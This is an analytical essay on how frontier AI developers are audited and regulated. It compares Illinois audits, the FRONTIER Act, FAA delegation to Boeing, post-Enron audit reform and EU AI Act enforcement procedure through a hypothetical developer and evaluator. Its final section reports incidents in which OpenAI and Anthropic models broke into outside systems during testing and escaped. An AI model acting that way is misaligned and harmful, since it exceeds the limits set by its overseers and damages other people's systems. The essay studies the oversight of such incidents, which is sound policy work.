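Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. According to the National Law Review, auditors must be independent, free of financial conflicts and expert in the safety of frontier models. They assess whether a company has substantially complied with the Act, a narrower question than whether its model is safe enough to use. The state's leverage is over the developer, because its Attorney General can seek a penalty from a company that fails to get the required audit. Halden would therefore have good reason to check that its auditor qualified.

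Anthropic's October draft would let a developer pay its evaluator, but not make the payment depend on the result. Evaluators would vouch for their own independence. California applies the same payment rule to its designated evaluators. The FRONTIER Act applies the rule to the auditors who check whether large developers follow their own safety plans, and also forbids a developer and its auditor to have a financial interest in each other. The Act has no such rules for licensed evaluators, who make the more important judgement of whether the plans are good enough. The Under Secretary could add the rules by regulation, but putting them in the bill would be safer.

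A ban on paying for results stops the crudest kind of bribe. It would not change Marlow's calculation, however, because Halden can still pay the agreed fee, read the report and hire a friendlier firm next year. The FRONTIER Act does not give evaluators a fixed term of several years or require the developer to get the regulator's consent to change them, though either rule would do more than the ban to protect Marlow.

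### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

In aviation, the evaluator can be an employee of the company being evaluated. The FAA has long let manufacturers' engineers check designs on its behalf. It used to appoint these engineers itself. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed them, and the FAA supervised their unit as a whole.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In its final report of September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that some of the Boeing engineers who represented the FAA had failed to pass on important information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and judged the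 result catastrophic. Some of the engineers who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the engineers who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Not every inquiry blamed delegation itself. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective. Three months earlier, an international panel of regulators had reported that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The two findings are compatible, because an agency can leave many checks to a company's engineers but must know enough to recognise which ones to do itself.

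Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over the engineers. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each person a maker of large aircraft selects for this work, and lets it fine managers who interfere with them. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's new structure was better but still left room for retaliation, for example through decisions about pay. In 2019 the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft, and it didn't return any of that work until September 2025. An AI regulator could similarly take one kind of test away from a weak evaluator and let it keep the rest.

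Marlow's staff would be better protected from pressure than Boeing's engineers, because Halden could not cut their pay or block their promotion. Halden could still decline to renew Marlow's contract, which is how audit clients put pressure on their auditors.

### Audit firms after Enron

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off its Enron work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits. In July 2002 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Enron's board had failed to ensure the auditor's independence, because it let Andersen do consulting and internal auditing alongside the outside audit.

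The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law that month, let companies go on paying their auditors but changed the conditions:

- An auditor may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits.
- Independent directors, not managers, hire, pay and oversee the auditor.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.
- A new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. The SEC appoints its members and reviews its penalties.

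The board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They concentrate on riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but strict rules have not made auditors reliable. The inspectors have conflicts of interest too. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because its staff had used leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG had obtained some of this information through people it hired from the board.

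Andersen's collapse left four large international audit firms, and regulators have been wary of losing another. Frontier AI may have even fewer evaluators. If Marlow assessed three of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would leave all three needing a new evaluator at once, so the Under Secretary might avoid making the finding that requires revocation. Fines and suspensions would be easier to use.

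The rule on independent directors may also work less well for AI. Shareholders lose money when a company's accounts are false, so directors who represent them have a reason to want an honest auditor. But many of the people a dangerous model could kill own no shares in the developer, so Halden's directors could serve their shareholders faithfully and still prefer a lenient evaluator.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

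*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Some factories, chosen at random, instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone else might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

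The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which one mattered most. Repeating a measurement of smoke is also easier than repeating a judgement about a model's benefits and risks. But a second firm could rerun many of Marlow's tests, and the FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings.

Congress could adopt the rest of the Gujarat system by having the Under Secretary collect the fees and assign evaluators by lot. Halden could then no longer replace Marlow for writing a harsh report, and the Under Secretary could not steer a friendly evaluator to a favoured company. With only two or three licensed firms, though, a poor evaluator would keep getting assignments until the Under Secretary was willing to revoke its licence.

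## The European Union: one institution investigates, decides and fines

The EU's AI Act does not require a licence to train or release a general-purpose AI model. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, can tell a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, which would have much the same effect in Europe as revoking a licence. The Commission also investigates the developer, decides whether it broke the rules and sets any fine.

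The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If Halden planned to sell its model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it would. It would also have to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's power to restrict a model covers its availability on the market, so if Halden skipped a test in an American data centre, the Commission could keep the finished model out of Europe but probably could not stop the training run.

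### From a warning to a fine

Only the Commission may enforce these rules, under *Article 88* of the Act (as reproduced and annotated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk). The Commission must entrust the work to its AI Office, which is part of its digital department. The Act gives some tasks to the office and others to the Commission, but this does not separate the roles, because a definition reproduced in the institute's copy of *Article 90* makes every reference to the AI Office a reference to the Commission.

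| Step | Who acts | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Warning (Article 90) | A scientific panel of outside experts | A majority of members suspects a concrete risk at EU level |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The AI Office prepares it and the Commission issues it | The request must give its purpose and a deadline |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
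| Measures, including recall (Article 93) | The Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The Commission can act without waiting for a warning. The Future of Life Institute explains that national regulators can ask it to act, and that companies that build products on a model can complain about the model's developer. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, informal "technical compliance dialogues" remain the AI Office's first tool, and it may use its formal powers when these are not enough.

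The Commission announced the appointment of the panel's members on June 1, 2026. There are 60 of them, so a formal warning needs at least 31 votes. Once the AI Office has all the information it asks for, it has two weeks to decide whether to act on the warning, and the panel cannot force it to.

Article 93 sets a clearer test for a mild measure than for a severe one. The Commission can ask Halden to add safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, a restriction, withdrawal or recall has no such condition and only has to be necessary and appropriate. A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to settlements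 in EU competition cases.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. The same maximum applies to withholding a document, refusing access to a model and ignoring a recall. The Act calls a recall a "request", and a fine is the only penalty it expressly provides if the developer refuses. The Act has no prison terms, and Article 101 mentions periodic penalties but does not clearly create them.

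The 27 commissioners, one from each member state, make major decisions together and can do so by majority vote. The AI Office's staff work under Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, who would normally propose a decision against Halden to the others. Most of the commissioners voting would therefore have had no part in the investigation, but they would rely on a file her staff had prepared. No national leader can dismiss a commissioner over a vote, so commissioners have more protection than members of an American commission now have. But they have a conflict of interest, because the Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry, and most of the frontier developers it regulates are that industry's American competitors.

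### More procedure for a fine than for a recall

Before fining Halden, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and consider its reply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, would give Halden at least 21 days to answer in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, so Halden could not question the expert who had tested its model.

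Halden could see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the whole file without redactions but could not share what they read with Halden. This protects competitors' secrets, but it also prevents the engineers who know the model best from helping to interpret some of the evidence. Halden would have no right to see the panel's internal papers and might never learn how the panel's members had argued about the danger.

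The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging of what the Commission's testers do with the model. This stops the developer from learning the tests and preparing for them. But if the testers reported that Halden's model could help make a weapon, Halden might be unable to check how they got that result. The regulation could require the testers to keep their own log and show it to Halden's outside experts.

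These rights of reply and access apply only in cases that may end in a fine. For a restriction or recall, Halden would rely on Article 94 (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page), which applies the protections in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Under Article 18, an authority must give its exact reasons and normally allow a company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Commission would be reviewing its own decision. As under US export law, a developer gets a fuller procedure before a fine than before losing access to a market.

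The new regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding, meaning evidence that on first examination points to a violation. The Commission therefore could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. The regulation sets no expiry date for these orders.

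The Commission's power to order interim measures may not survive a legal challenge. Articles 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention it. The Commission wrote it into a regulation that the Act authorised it to adopt on the conduct of evaluations and on procedure in fine cases. Under EU law, an implementing regulation may fill in a statute's details but may not add to the statute. In competition law and in the EU's law on online platforms, the legislature itself granted this power. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that Article 94 allows for urgency. But Article 93 lets it "request" a restriction, while the regulation lets it order one. Halden would therefore have a serious argument that the Commission had given itself a power that the Act does not provide.

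### Who may advise the Commission

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* governs the scientific panel. Members serve renewable two-year terms, during which they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare their interests and those of close relatives. The Commission appoints the members and can dismiss those who break these rules.

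The regulation sets no minimum gap between leaving a developer and joining the panel, so a researcher could resign from Halden's main competitor in May and start in June after declaring the previous job. The rules are somewhat stricter for experts who evaluate a model for the Commission. The Commission must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer may object to an expert. However, an objection can end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

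Members are paid only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so they gain nothing directly by raising an alarm on their own initiative. They also need the Commission to renew their terms, which could discourage some from criticising its inaction.

If a warning leads to action, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures. The regulation does not exclude members who wrote the warning or voted for it. The same expert could therefore warn that Halden's model is dangerous and then help decide whether to withdraw it. With 60 experts available, the Commission could choose three who did not write the warning.

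### The same complaint in competition law

In EU competition law, the Commission investigates cartels and abuses of market power, brings the charges, and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The officials who build a case usually also draft the final decision, and the commissioners vote on it without having heard the company themselves. Companies have objected to this combination of roles for decades, and critics say it makes the Commission both prosecutor and judge. The Commission's defenders reply that independent courts can correct its mistakes.

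In 1982 the Commission responded by creating the post of hearing officer. Hearing officers now report to the competition commissioner, not the department that investigates. They run the oral hearing, settle disputes over deadlines and access to the file, and tell the commissioners whether the department respected the company's rights, but they don't decide whether the company broke the law.

The AI procedure has no hearing officer. If Halden and the AI Office disagreed about a redacted document, the Commission would settle the dispute itself. The Commission created the hearing officer post for competition cases by its own decision, so it could probably create one for AI cases without an amendment to the Act.

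The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, considered the broader complaint in *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011). Italy's competition authority had fined the company €6 million for fixing the price of diabetes tests. Menarini argued that it had never had a hearing before an independent court with full power over the case. The Court agreed that the fine was severe enough to count as criminal under the European Convention on Human Rights. It still ruled against Menarini, 6–1, because an administrative body may impose such a fine if a court can then examine the facts and the law and overturn the decision in every respect. The majority found that the Italian judges had carried out such a review, although the dissenting judge thought it had been too limited.

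The EU has not joined the Convention, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an equivalent right to a court. In *Schindler* (2013), a case about a cartel of lift manufacturers, the EU's Court of Justice relied on *Menarini* when it upheld the Commission's power to impose fines. Under US law, too, combining the roles of investigator and decision-maker is not unlawful in itself.

This reasoning applies well to fines under the AI Act. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over them, so EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine according to their own view of the right amount.

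### Why later review does less for an urgent halt

Unlimited jurisdiction does not extend to a restriction or recall. In those cases, the judges would review only whether the Commission had acted lawfully, and they could annul the measure but not replace it with a milder one. They would check the facts and the law, but on a complex technical judgement they normally look only for a manifest error, much as American judges would defer to officials over an emergency order. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice made this review more demanding by requiring judges to check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and that it can support the Commission's conclusion.

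That may be enough in law, because *Menarini* concerned a punishment and a recall is meant to prevent harm. The human rights court accepts narrower review outside criminal cases. In *Bryan v. United Kingdom* (1995), local officials had ordered a farmer to demolish two buildings, and the courts could review the order only on points of law. The human rights court found this review sufficient, partly because a planning inspector had already held a proper hearing and decided the disputed facts. Halden would have no such inspector, so *Bryan* only partly supports narrower review of an ordinary recall. It supports narrower review of an urgent recall even less, because the Commission might not have heard Halden at all.

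The bigger difficulty is how long appeals can take. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and Intel did not finally win its challenge until 2024. A company appealing a fine can usually give a bank guarantee instead of paying, and a court can return any money already paid. But if Halden's model stayed off the market for even one year, winning an appeal would be worth little.

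Suing does not suspend the measure, so Halden would need a court to suspend it quickly. The president of the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, can do so if the company has a serious case, faces serious and irreparable harm, and has an interest in suspension that outweighs the interests against it. Lost sales seldom count as irreparable, because damages can make up for them. The president can act fast, however. On July 3, 2001, the Commission ordered the data company IMS Health to license its system for organising drug-sales figures to competitors. The president provisionally suspended that order on August 10 and extended the suspension in October. But the delay in that case mainly affected competing businesses. The president would be much more reluctant to suspend an order against a model that the Commission believed could help someone make a biological weapon.

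The Commission has little experience of urgent orders. Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight* counted only one case of interim measures under the current competition rules as of December 2025. That order, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, came nearly four months after the Commission had sent its objections. An order against a dangerous model would have to come much sooner, leaving less time to find mistakes. If the order expired soon unless a judge extended it, the full review promised in *Menarini* would be more useful to Halden than if it came in a judgment years later.

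### The enquiries to Anthropic and OpenAI

The first test of these powers concerns incidents over the summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing. Both companies had briefed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to officials cited in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2. On August 29 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and post-release monitoring.

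The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its information requests. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found that the documents volunteered by the two companies were insufficient. Virkkunen had called a meeting of the scientific panel on October 9, where she went through the incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The panel is not known to have issued a formal warning.

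On Friday, November 6, the office sent both companies more specific questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, a regulator that depends on their reports will miss some incidents even when the companies report honestly.

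The replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Citing unnamed people, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would start the procedure that can lead to a fine, but it would not mean that either company had broken the law.

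Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico's source that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This reading is strained, because a developer puts a model on the market by supplying it to customers, and a model that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone.

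Bloomberg's sources describe a better theory, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to address dangers that arise from development as well as from use. The companies would still cite the exemption for testing. The Commission's position would be strongest for a model that was already on sale in Europe when it was tested, or for a close variant of such a model.

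Virkkunen's public remarks could give the companies a further objection, since she would help decide the case. In October, AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quoted her as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. In November she said that agents had escaped and caused damage. EU law requires the Commission to be impartial, but EU courts have been reluctant to annul decisions over such comments. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), a sugar cartel case, the Court of Justice criticised the Commission's premature public statements but let its decision stand, because nothing showed that the Commission would have decided differently without them. Virkkunen's comments about damage also largely repeat what the companies have disclosed.

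The Commission also faces pressure from President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The AI Office is short-staffed too. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small office facing two well-funded developers may prefer to accept binding commitments on how they isolate their tests rather than spend years litigating whether the Act covers testing.

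The exemption may not cover incomplete answers about the tests, even if it covers the tests. Both companies sell other models in Europe, so the Commission can demand information to check whether they comply with the Act. If either company's November 24 reply left out an incident that the questions covered, the Commission could fine that company for the omission.
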